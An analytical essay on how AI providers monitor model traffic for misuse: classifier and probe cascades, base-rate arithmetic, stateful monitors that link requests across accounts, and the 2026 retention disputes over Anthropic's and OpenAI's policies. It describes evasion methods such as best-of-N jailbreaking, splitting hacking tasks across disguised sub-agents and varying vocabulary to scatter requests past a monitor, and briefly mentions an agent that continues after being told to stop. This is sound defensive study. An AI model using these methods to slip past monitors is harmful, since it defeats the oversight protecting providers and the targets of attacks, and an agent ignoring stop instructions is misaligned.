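Greenblatt thought monitoring for cybercrime could be less reliable. Thousands of people already hack for a living, and an AI model adds to the damage mainly by making their work cheaper. The provider therefore needs to limit the total help it gives hackers, but can tolerate some of them getting through. It can't limit this monitoring to a separate model, because its main model has to be good at programming. He accepted that privacy concerns might block monitoring of the main model, and thought providers should tell users plainly that what they send to a powerful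 model isn't private.

In a related discussion, he suggested that people could review the most suspicious 0.01% to 1% of requests, depending on the use. A small biology service might manage even 1%. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, 1% is a million conversations, which would occupy about 2,000 full-time readers at a minute each. Reviewing 0.01%, or 10,000 a day, is more realistic for general chat.

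### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them violate its policies. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be very good for a system that classifies all kinds of conversation.

It flags 90 of the violating conversations but also about 100,000 innocent ones, and reading them all would take more than 200 full-time reviewers.

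The provider therefore runs a second check on only the flagged conversations. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it keeps 81 of the 90 violating conversations and about 1,000 of the 100,000 innocent ones.

| | Violating | Innocent | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
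| Flagged by both checks | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |

Two or three people could read these in a day, and about one conversation in 13 would be real misuse.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change the odds. Before any check, the odds that a conversation is violating are about one to a million. A flag multiplies those odds by the check's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, which is 0.9/0.001, or 900, for the first check and 0.9/0.01, or 90, for the second. Together, the two flags multiply the odds by 81,000, to about 0.08 to one. For half of the flags to be correct, the checks would have to multiply the odds by a million.

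Stefan Axelsson made this point in 1999 about intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in a computer network's records. Break-ins are so rare among ordinary events that a detector's usefulness depends mostly on how few false alarms it raises. In this example, giving the first check perfect sensitivity would flag ten more violating conversations a day, while halving its false positive rate would flag 50,000 fewer innocent ones.

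In theory, a provider could keep adding checks. A third check as accurate as the second would leave 73 violating conversations and only ten innocent ones flagged.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the two checks err independently. That assumption is as optimistic for classifiers as it is for human reviewers, since both checks may wrongly flag the same innocent conversation.

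The next table covers the case where the second check is worse at clearing innocent conversations that the first check has already flagged, but still keeps 81 of the violating ones.

| Second check's false positive rate on those conversations | Innocent conversations that reach people | Share of what people read that is misuse | Full-time readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1,000 | 7.5% | 2 |
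| 5% | 5,000 | 1.6% | 11 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 0.4% | 42 |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | 100,000 | 0.08% | 209 |

Evidence from Google suggests that the independent case is unrealistic for cybersecurity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of the harmless security requests that experts had picked for their resemblance to attacks. A first check will probably forward many conversations like those security requests. At a false positive rate of 14%, reviewers in the example would receive 14,000 innocent conversations a day instead of 1,000.

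Shared blind spots about real misuse do less harm at this stage. If the second check misses only cases that the first has already missed, all 90 flagged cases reach human reviewers instead of 81. The provider therefore needs checks that wrongly flag different innocent conversations.

One way to get such disagreement is to use different kinds of checks. In tests on attempts to extract weapons information, *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that two classifier models' scores resembled each other more than either's resembled the scores of a probe. A probe reads the internal activations of the model that is writing the reply. Averaging a probe's score with a classifier's stopped more of these attempts than either did alone. But the test covered attempts at misuse, so it doesn't show whether a probe and a classifier would wrongly flag the same innocent people.

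### How a probe works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and transforms that list layer by layer before it produces the next token. The activations carry information about what the text means. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score:

score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The *x* values are the activations. The provider finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* by training the probe on labelled examples. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

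A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has to compute anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the separate four-billion-parameter model as a classifier needs about eight billion, about 20,000 times as many. Anthropic found in 2025 that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model being probed.

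Training a probe to work in the middle of a reply is harder because a label usually covers a whole exchange (a prompt and its reply), and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to score harmless openings as harmful. Anthropic's researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

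### Passing only the suspicious cases on

A probe can serve as the first tier of a cascade like OpenAI's, in which a model that uses more computing power examines only what the first tier flags. A false alarm from the probe then takes some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user, so the provider can set the probe's threshold low and miss less misuse.

In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. An earlier version used a small language model in place of the probe. That model passed on 10% of traffic, but because it ran on everything, it accounted for 77% of the system's compute. Replacing it with a probe cut the system's total compute about eightfold.

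Anthropic tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. It marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the design that Anthropic published in 2025. These are refusals by software, and the paper doesn't report how many conversations people read. The rates are also per query. With five queries per conversation, 100 million conversations a day would produce 250,000 refusals, and nearly all would be mistakes if misuse is as rare as one in a million.

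The system's sensitivity to real misuse is unknown. Anthropic instead had people try to defeat it, for about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight weapons questions in the test. The result is impressive, but the counts are too small to show that this version is more robust than the previous one, in which testers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts.

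Google uses its second check only for uncertain cases. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe decides the cases with clearly high or low scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the 8% in between. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either check alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, although the margins of error were wide. Because attacks are so rare, the weighting counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to choosing conversations for people to read, since every flag has been checked twice.

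Cascades can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one that passes cases from activation probes to a reviewing model, then to automated investigation, and finally to people. OpenAI uses it mainly to catch misbehaviour by its own models in internal traffic.

### A probe for cyber misuse

The most detailed recent figures come from Reflection AI, which makes open models. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe reads one layer at every token and keeps a running memory, so its score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one.

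The training data consisted of 52,387 traces, which are complete records of an AI agent's session, including its reasoning and tool use. They came from real deployments, outside suppliers and an automated system that generates attacks. A language model divided each trace into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless. With these labels, the probe learned to locate the harm within a trace, so its score can fall again when the model refuses.

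The researchers set two alarm thresholds for the probe, one to flag at most 1% of the harmless traces in a separate validation set and the other to flag at most 5%. They then ran the probe on 6,282 new traces.

| | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful traces flagged | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Harmful chunks flagged | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 0.98% | 5.44% |

At the 5% setting, the best of three language models used as classifiers flagged 72.7% of the harmful chunks. The probe did better partly because it specialises in cyber misuse and because the general-purpose models had only one attempt at each chunk.

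Running the probe reduced the model's output slightly. With 64 simultaneous users, the reduction was 4.8% when the probe shared the model's four chips and 0.6% when it had its own. However, that fifth chip increased the number of chips by 25%.

Harmful traces made up 45% of the test set, so at the 5% setting about 93% of the flagged traces were harmful. If the same probe ran on 100 million conversations with 100 violating ones, only about one flag in 58,000 would be correct.

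### Error rates on live traffic

A false positive rate measured on one kind of traffic can be badly wrong for another. Alfano and colleagues also ran their probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users. The probe flagged 0.09% of them at the 1% setting and 0.56% at the 5% setting. These rates are about a tenth of those on the test set, where the harmless traces were deliberately difficult. The next table applies both sets of rates to the example of 100 million conversations a day.

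| Setting | Violating conversations flagged | False flags at the test-set rate | False flags at the coding-session rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 980,000 | 90,000 |
| 5% | 94 | 5.4 million | 560,000 |

Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one catches 14 more offenders a day. Each additional offender caught adds about 320,000 false flags at the test-set rate, or 34,000 at the coding-session rate. Even the lowest figure in the table is far too many for people to read, so the provider would still need a second check. That figure is also uncertain, because the 0.09% is based on three flagged sessions.

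Sensitivity is just as hard to carry over. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of the harmful traces the researchers generated but only 72.7% of those from real deployments, where it also raised more false alarms. A provider that tested only on its own synthetic examples would have greatly overestimated its monitoring.

Kramár and colleagues found a far larger drop in detection when prompts became longer. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, because it averaged its score over the whole text and the harmful part barely changed the average. A redesigned probe that used the highest score from any short stretch of text missed only 3% of the attacks in very long prompts. But it still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of those.

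Public benchmarks usually allow many more false alarms than a provider could tolerate. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In some, the user splits a harmful job into requests that each look innocent, and in others the agent receives a malicious instruction from a tool or document. They compared 17 monitor configurations, allowing each to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts, and most caught between 78% and 96% of the split-up jobs. But at 100 million conversations a day, a 10% false positive rate means ten million false flags daily, and the benchmark doesn't establish how many jobs the monitors would catch at a rate of 0.1%.

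When malicious instructions came from tools, a monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation did little better than chance at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. When the researchers had it judge the agent's latest action instead, it separated them almost perfectly. A monitor that works very well on the misuse its designers had in mind can therefore be nearly useless on another kind.

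Most monitors also flagged transcripts at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the job. On the divided jobs, the best monitor did this in half of the transcripts, and most of the mistimed flags came too early. Poor timing is a serious fault in a system that blocks conversations automatically, but it matters less if the flag only sends the conversation to a reviewer, who can read on and see what happened.

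Refusals caused more trouble, with most monitors still flagging 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first sign of harm. The researchers count these as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider looking for offenders might want to see them anyway, since the user did ask for help. But if the provider's aim is to prevent damage, reviewing them would take up reviewers' time and intrude on users' privacy when the model had already refused.

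### Whose conversations reviewers read

If the two checks err independently, reviewers in the main example read about 1,000 innocent conversations a day, or one in 100,000. Flagging concentrates that exposure on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, whereas a random sample would spread it evenly.

Most users would never have a conversation read, but the figures from Kramár and colleagues suggest that some could have several read each year. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless security requests that resembled attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14%. Even if their errors were independent, both would flag about one such request in 100. A security engineer who sends two of these requests a day would send about 500 in a working year, and reviewers would read about five of them.

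Reviewers also have more reason to open the flagged conversations with care than a random one, because one in 13 may be a crime. That makes the intrusion easier to justify for each conversation, though perhaps not to the engineer. (Critics who object to automated scoring itself would not accept even this, since it covers everybody.)

### Misuse that the first check misses

In the main example, the first check misses ten violating conversations a day, so they never reach the second check or a human reviewer. These conversations are more likely to involve unfamiliar or well-disguised misuse than to be a random tenth of all misuse. If they were random, the provider might accept missing them, because it would still catch most repeat offenders eventually.

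Random audits could reveal the violations the first check misses, but there are only ten among 99.9 million unflagged conversations, so reviewers would need to read about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The second check is much easier to audit. It dismisses about 99,000 conversations a day, nine of which are violations, so reviewers would need to read about 33,000 for the same chance, which is roughly 70 days' work for one person. A provider can therefore learn fairly well what its second check gets wrong but very little about what its first check misses.

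Determined users also adapt to whatever the provider deploys. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam and found that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and a real one would learn from every block or ban. Even without that feedback, 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test had at least one successful attack that the probe didn't flag. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did little against attackers who adapt, and Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmark results probably overstate real safety because attackers adapt.

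Having a model assess its own conversations can catch some of the misuse that the other checks miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After every reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude returns a brief assessment that includes the type of harm, whether it refused, and a priority score for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Reviewers can start with the highest-priority conversations, which is close to Greenblatt's idea of reading the most suspicious fraction.

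At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is good evidence that scoring all traffic in a new way can uncover misuse that existing filters miss. But the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that neither flagged doesn't count as a miss.

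## The case for storing traffic and linking requests

Some misuse looks harmless in each conversation and shows only when someone reads several together. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Thousands of engineers ask each of those questions for good reasons, but a person who asks both about the same company may be preparing to break into it.

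A provider can't find this kind of misuse by reviewing more traffic or using better classifiers, as long as it judges each conversation separately and then discards it. Even an expert who read every conversation, but forgot each one before opening the next, would rightly pass both conversations in Houze's example, because neither contains anything wrong. A stricter expert who flagged them anyway would also flag all the engineers.

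Linked monitoring means analysing many requests together, across sessions or accounts. The provider has to keep earlier requests until later ones arrive, and it has to work out which ones belong together.

### How weak signals add up

A weak signal is something in a user's requests that is only somewhat more common among offenders than among innocent people. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker. The provider looks for 13 signals, each three times as likely to appear in an attacker's account as in an innocent one. A single signal raises the probability of misuse from one in a million to three in a million, which is far too low to act on. But if the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three. After all 13, the odds are

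3^13 / 1,000,000 = 1,594,323 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.6 to 1

which is a probability of about 61%. Ten signals would give less than 6%, and 15 would give 93%.

Counting accounts gives the same result. Among 100 million accounts, 100 belong to attackers. Suppose each signal appears in 90% of attackers' accounts and 30% of innocent ones. Any one signal then appears in about 30 million innocent accounts. All 13 appear together in about 16 innocent accounts and 25 attackers' accounts, so 61% of the accounts with all 13 belong to attackers.

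The other 75 attackers lack at least one of the 13 signals. If the provider also investigates accounts with 12 signals, it reaches 62 of the 100 attackers, but the number of innocent accounts it investigates rises from 16 to about 500. Reviewers could still examine them all, though they would be reading whole accounts instead of single conversations.

### Why signals from one account are rarely independent

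An innocent person who shows one signal is more likely than other people to show the others, but the calculation assumes this isn't so. For example, companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester asks about software flaws, remote access and detection tools because the job involves all three.

Suppose 10,000 of the innocent accounts (one in 10,000) belong to such professionals, and each signal is as common in their accounts as in attackers'. About 2,500 of the professionals' accounts would then show all 13 signals, along with the 25 attackers' accounts and 16 other innocent ones. The probability that an account showing all 13 signals belongs to an attacker would fall from 61% to about 1%.

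Adding more signals of the same kind wouldn't help. The provider still couldn't tell the 100 attackers from the 10,000 professionals, so the probability couldn't rise above 1%. The signals mostly show that the user works in security, and the original calculation counted that one fact 13 times. The provider needs signals that separate attackers from professionals, such as a target with no connection to the user's employer, or a customer's access key suddenly being used in a new country.

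Signals from different accounts are more likely to be independent. Strangers rarely take an interest in the same obscure company's network in the same week, so if five new accounts do, one group probably controls them. Even this pattern can mislead, since 30 students on a security course may all work through the same exercise on the same evening.

Dependence can also make a combination of requests stronger evidence of misuse than the formula suggests. Two requests may each be common among innocent users, but almost nobody except an attacker would send both. Adding up separate scores would miss this, so a person or a language model has to read the requests together.

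### How long the provider keeps the data

Suppose an attacker sends one revealing request every 31 days, each carrying one of the independent signals from the first calculation. The retention period limits how many of these requests the provider can have on record at once.

| Retention period | Telling requests held at once | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 3 in a million |
| 90 days | 3 | 27 in a million |
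| 180 days | 6 | 0.07% |
| 365 days | 12 | 35% |
| 372 days | 13 | 61% |

With a 30-day limit, the provider deletes each revealing request the day before the next one arrives, so it is no better able to find this campaign than a provider that stores nothing. But keeping data longer exposes many more people. At 100 million conversations a day, a 30-day store holds three billion conversations and a 372-day store holds about 37 billion, nearly all of them innocent.

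Even a short retention period hinders attackers, because they have to work slowly to escape it. Many attacks are also fast. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through, and software can send them all in an afternoon. Patient attackers are harder to catch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic hasn't said how long the monitoring window is in its newer system, so outsiders can't work out what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out.

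A provider could delete the text after 30 days and keep only a running suspicion score for each account. This would catch the monthly campaign if the provider recognised each signal when it arrived. It would fail if a request looked suspicious only after a later one arrived, because the provider would already have deleted the text. Keeping a suspicion score on people for a year is also a privacy problem, particularly for the penetration testers.

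### Grouping requests as they arrive

A provider can search stored logs to find a campaign after the damage is done. To stop one in progress, it has to link each request to earlier ones before the model answers. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a system that does this for cyberattacks. "Stateful" means the monitor keeps a record of earlier requests.

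In the test attack, a supervising model divides a hacking exercise into small jobs and gives each one to a separate AI agent, as though it came from a different account. The supervisor describes the jobs as ordinary engineering, which hides the overall aim from the agents. The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which solved none of ten difficult exercises by itself. When it directed agents running the stronger GPT-5.2, it solved about 37% of the exercises with the purpose disguised.

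At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught only about 20% of these attacks, although it caught nearly every attack that divided the task within a single conversation.

The stateful monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings.
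3. The system compares that list with the centre of each existing group of conversations. It adds the conversation to the nearest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. The group keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates, in order of their scores.

This grouping takes little enough computation to run on live traffic. If a million stored conversations form 1,000 groups, matching a new conversation to a group takes only 1,000 comparisons, one with each group's centre. Regrouping everything from scratch would take on the order of a trillion, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of stored conversations.

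A language model judges the group when the new request scores just below the threshold for outright refusal, or when the group has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions. The system measures that material by adding up the group's highest scores, and it also requires a minimum number of conversations above a set score. Several moderate signals can therefore trigger a judgment that none would trigger alone. The judge reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow or refuse the new request. Brown and colleagues instruct it to treat matching evidence from different sessions as stronger than repetition within one session, which is sensible because one user's requests closely resemble each other.

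They tested the monitor on 50 distributed attacks, hidden among harmless records of coding agents and web chats. One set of runs had ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, and another had 100. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the same safety instructions but had no memory of other sessions.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
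|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The standard monitor had to refuse more than twice as many harmless conversations as the stateful monitor to catch 85% of the attacks in the larger background. The stateful monitor also flagged attacks sooner, after about 25 harmful steps in the slowest cases, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught only 68% of the attacks. For about 99% of requests, it added almost no delay over the standard monitor because it rarely uses the judge.

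These results support linking requests, but they also weaken the claim that only linking can find such misuse. The standard monitor caught more than half of the attacks with no memory of earlier requests. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, and an attacker who sends dozens will often send one that is recognizably harmful. The argument that reviewing requests separately can't work, however many are reviewed, applies only to campaigns in which every request looks harmless, which usually wasn't true of these attacks.

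The false positive rates are also much too high for a large provider. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1.47% means about 1.5 million wrongly refused conversations daily. Harmful conversations were roughly 10,000 times as common in the test as they would be at one in a million, and Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The harmless traffic came mostly from ordinary coding and web tasks, so the test shows little about how often the monitor would mistake a group of penetration testers for a criminal group.

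Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the system. They could see the system's scores and groupings, and made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. They found that an attacker could scatter related requests across several groups by changing the vocabulary, so the final version checks a set of related groups instead of only the nearest one. They also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Longer retention can therefore make detection worse if the provider isn't careful about which old evidence it uses.

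The monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. People who try to trick a model tend to reuse versions of the same trick, even when they switch accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within one conversation, activity beyond the first few thousand tokens helped little. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who puts great effort into disguising their requests can still complete part of a task.

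### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. The release came with a new rule, set out in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, that Anthropic would retain all prompts and outputs from "Mythos-class" models for 30 days on every platform that offered them, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

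The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It affected organisations with zero data retention, which could keep that arrangement for other Claude models but had to switch retention on to use the new ones. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the page that lists the models under the rule, describes 30 days as a minimum.

Anthropic's main reason was that it couldn't detect some attacks by looking at one request at a time. Its examples were best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which it said show up only when classifiers can "zoom out across many requests". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, Anthropic also said in the announcement that the data would help it reduce false positives. Fewer false positives would benefit innocent users, and a provider has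 trouble correcting its mistakes if it keeps no examples of them.

Storing and linking requests can also protect customers. Someone who steals a company's access key can use its account to attack the company's systems, staff or clients. Each request comes from a trusted customer's account and may look normal, so the provider has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of its own risks, finds this a more grounded argument for retention than the official one about long campaigns. Anthropic reported that it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across requests. A provider might therefore want to monitor even a bank that would never misuse a model itself.

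Anthropic limited who could see the stored data. Under the June terms, employees couldn't open a conversation unless Anthropic's systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers could then read it, using software that stopped them from copying or exporting the text. A tamper-proof log recorded every access, and reviewers couldn't suppress entries. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and obtain records of access. Anthropic would delete the data automatically after 30 days unless the law required keeping it or a safety investigation was using it.

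Anthropic later loosened the terms. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a newer version of the same page, gives a flag for "potential harm" as only one example of what can lead to human review, and it omits the sentence about preventing copying. The exception to deletion now covers anything Anthropic's automated systems have flagged, even without an investigation. That could be much more data, and most of it would probably come from false alarms.

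The new wording may only describe what Anthropic was already doing. *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. Under the rule, if a customer's conversation triggers a false alarm, Anthropic could keep it for two years instead of 30 days.

### Objections from customers

Within about a day, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the rule. *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the block covered internal use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but that staff could still use Claude models with zero data retention. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that the company feared sensitive information could leak through Anthropic's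 systems. Microsoft was meanwhile offering Fable 5 to its cloud customers under the same rule.

The zero data retention agreements that companies had negotiated no longer applied to Anthropic's best models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), an analysis for corporate security teams, stressed that companies could not opt out. It also warned that any software supplier could start using a Mythos-class model before its customers had assessed the risks. A hospital that avoided Fable 5 could still have its data pass through the model if a supplier used it.

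Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models on 12 June, citing the US government, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The rule remained in force. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) repeated an earlier warning to those professions to think carefully before giving the model sensitive documents.

Customers had specific objections to storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a company that adds another firm to hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Human review was a separate problem because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. Under those rules, an Anthropic reviewer is an outsider, however carefully Anthropic logs the access. Many customers accepted that a person should check flags, but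 wanted one of their own employees to do it.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, goes further and writes that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That is probably too sweeping, since the GDPR permits storage with a lawful basis. But a compliance department that is unsure whether it has one will often refuse to approve the models anyway.

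*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known tests of AI reasoning, decided not to run its verified tests on the model because it didn't want to expose its private test questions. The article also criticises Anthropic for not disclosing what its systems treat as unsafe, which leaves customers unable to predict when someone might read their prompts. It cites a copyright case brought by The New York Times, in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, whose data it had never held.

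The heads of security at two customers, Databricks (a data company) and Stripe (a payments company), endorsed the rule in the first day's version of Anthropic's page. A post by lebovic in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* includes a copy of that version. By September, Stripe was also praising a replacement for the rule that would let Stripe keep the logs itself.

### Anthropic's reply

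Anthropic defended the rule for most of the summer. In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, it predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but it still considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. OpenAI announced within days that it would keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models while testing another way to monitor them.

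On 20 August, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would let business customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage, an option that arrived in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the end of August, it also offered eligible customers zero data retention on both Fable models until the new storage was ready. The default for everyone else remained 30 days.

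This temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential. Anthropic could reply that established banks and hospitals are unlikely to attack anyone, and that its real-time classifiers still covered their traffic. But thieves who steal access keys would target these customers, and without stored data Anthropic loses its best means of noticing a theft. Anthropic most likely thought the added risk was tolerable for a few months and was unwilling to lose the business.

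There is little public evidence of what the rule achieved. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos and partly credits their safeguards. But attackers may have avoided the models with the strictest monitoring or gone undetected, and Fable 5 had been available for only about two months. The attacks that Anthropic caught by looking across requests are better evidence for linking, but they presumably took place on models that the 30-day rule didn't cover.

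## The case for monitoring that hides content from the provider

Finding a campaign that lasts for weeks requires storing the requests and reading them together, but the provider's staff don't have to do either. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built linked and judged requests without a human reviewer. Supporters of hidden monitoring would leave this work to software and give the provider's employees only a safety signal, without the text behind it.

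Their best argument is that a user's employer, rather than the provider, should judge an alert. In the earlier example of weak signals, 10,000 penetration testers looked the same as 100 attackers, and a provider's reviewer could read everything in a tester's account and still be unsure. The company that employs the tester can settle the matter with a phone call. Its security team usually has the right to see the text already, so a review by that team exposes much less than a stranger's would.

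Monitoring that hides content from the provider also makes the provider's stored data less dangerous. If each customer holds the keys to its own stored conversations, a dishonest employee or a hacker who copies the data gets only encrypted text. Courts can demand whatever a provider can read. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, The New York Times' lawsuit has compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

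Many banks, hospitals and law firms objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, so for them the realistic alternative to monitoring that hides content from the provider is ordinary zero data retention. Compared with that, such monitoring would let the provider detect more misuse by these customers while exposing only a little more of their data.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed a system of this kind for business customers. Suppose a thief steals a hospital's access key and uses it for two weeks to plan a break-in to the hospital's network.

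The thief's requests go to the model as usual, and OpenAI's existing classifiers check each one separately. The prompts and responses then go into storage that the hospital controls. OpenAI said it was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

Automated systems analyze the hospital's related requests together. OpenAI wants them to detect people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. It also wants them to detect an AI agent that continues after being told to stop, which is a fault in the model rather than misuse by a person.

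If the software finds a pattern, the hospital receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to take action against the account, without its staff getting the content.

The hospital's security team can look up the requests in its own records, find the thief and cancel the key. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal by sharing whatever part of the record it chooses. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* describes the ordinary process, in which a user writes in and OpenAI may reassess the decision in light of any new information. OpenAI usually has the conversation already in those cases. Under Private Safety Processing, it has nothing to reassess unless the customer gives up some privacy, so a law firm might have to choose between losing access to the model and showing OpenAI a client's secrets.

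The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* names Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, citing Bloomberg. Databricks' head of security had endorsed Anthropic's retention rule in June, so at least one large customer was willing to consider both approaches. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT users on the Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, who never had zero data retention, so most of the people whose conversations a provider might read gain nothing from it.

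### Three arrangements in OpenAI's documentation

OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper at the same time. Its developer documentation now lists Private Safety Processing as an option and cites the white paper. It also describes two other arrangements for customers who have negotiated limits on storage.

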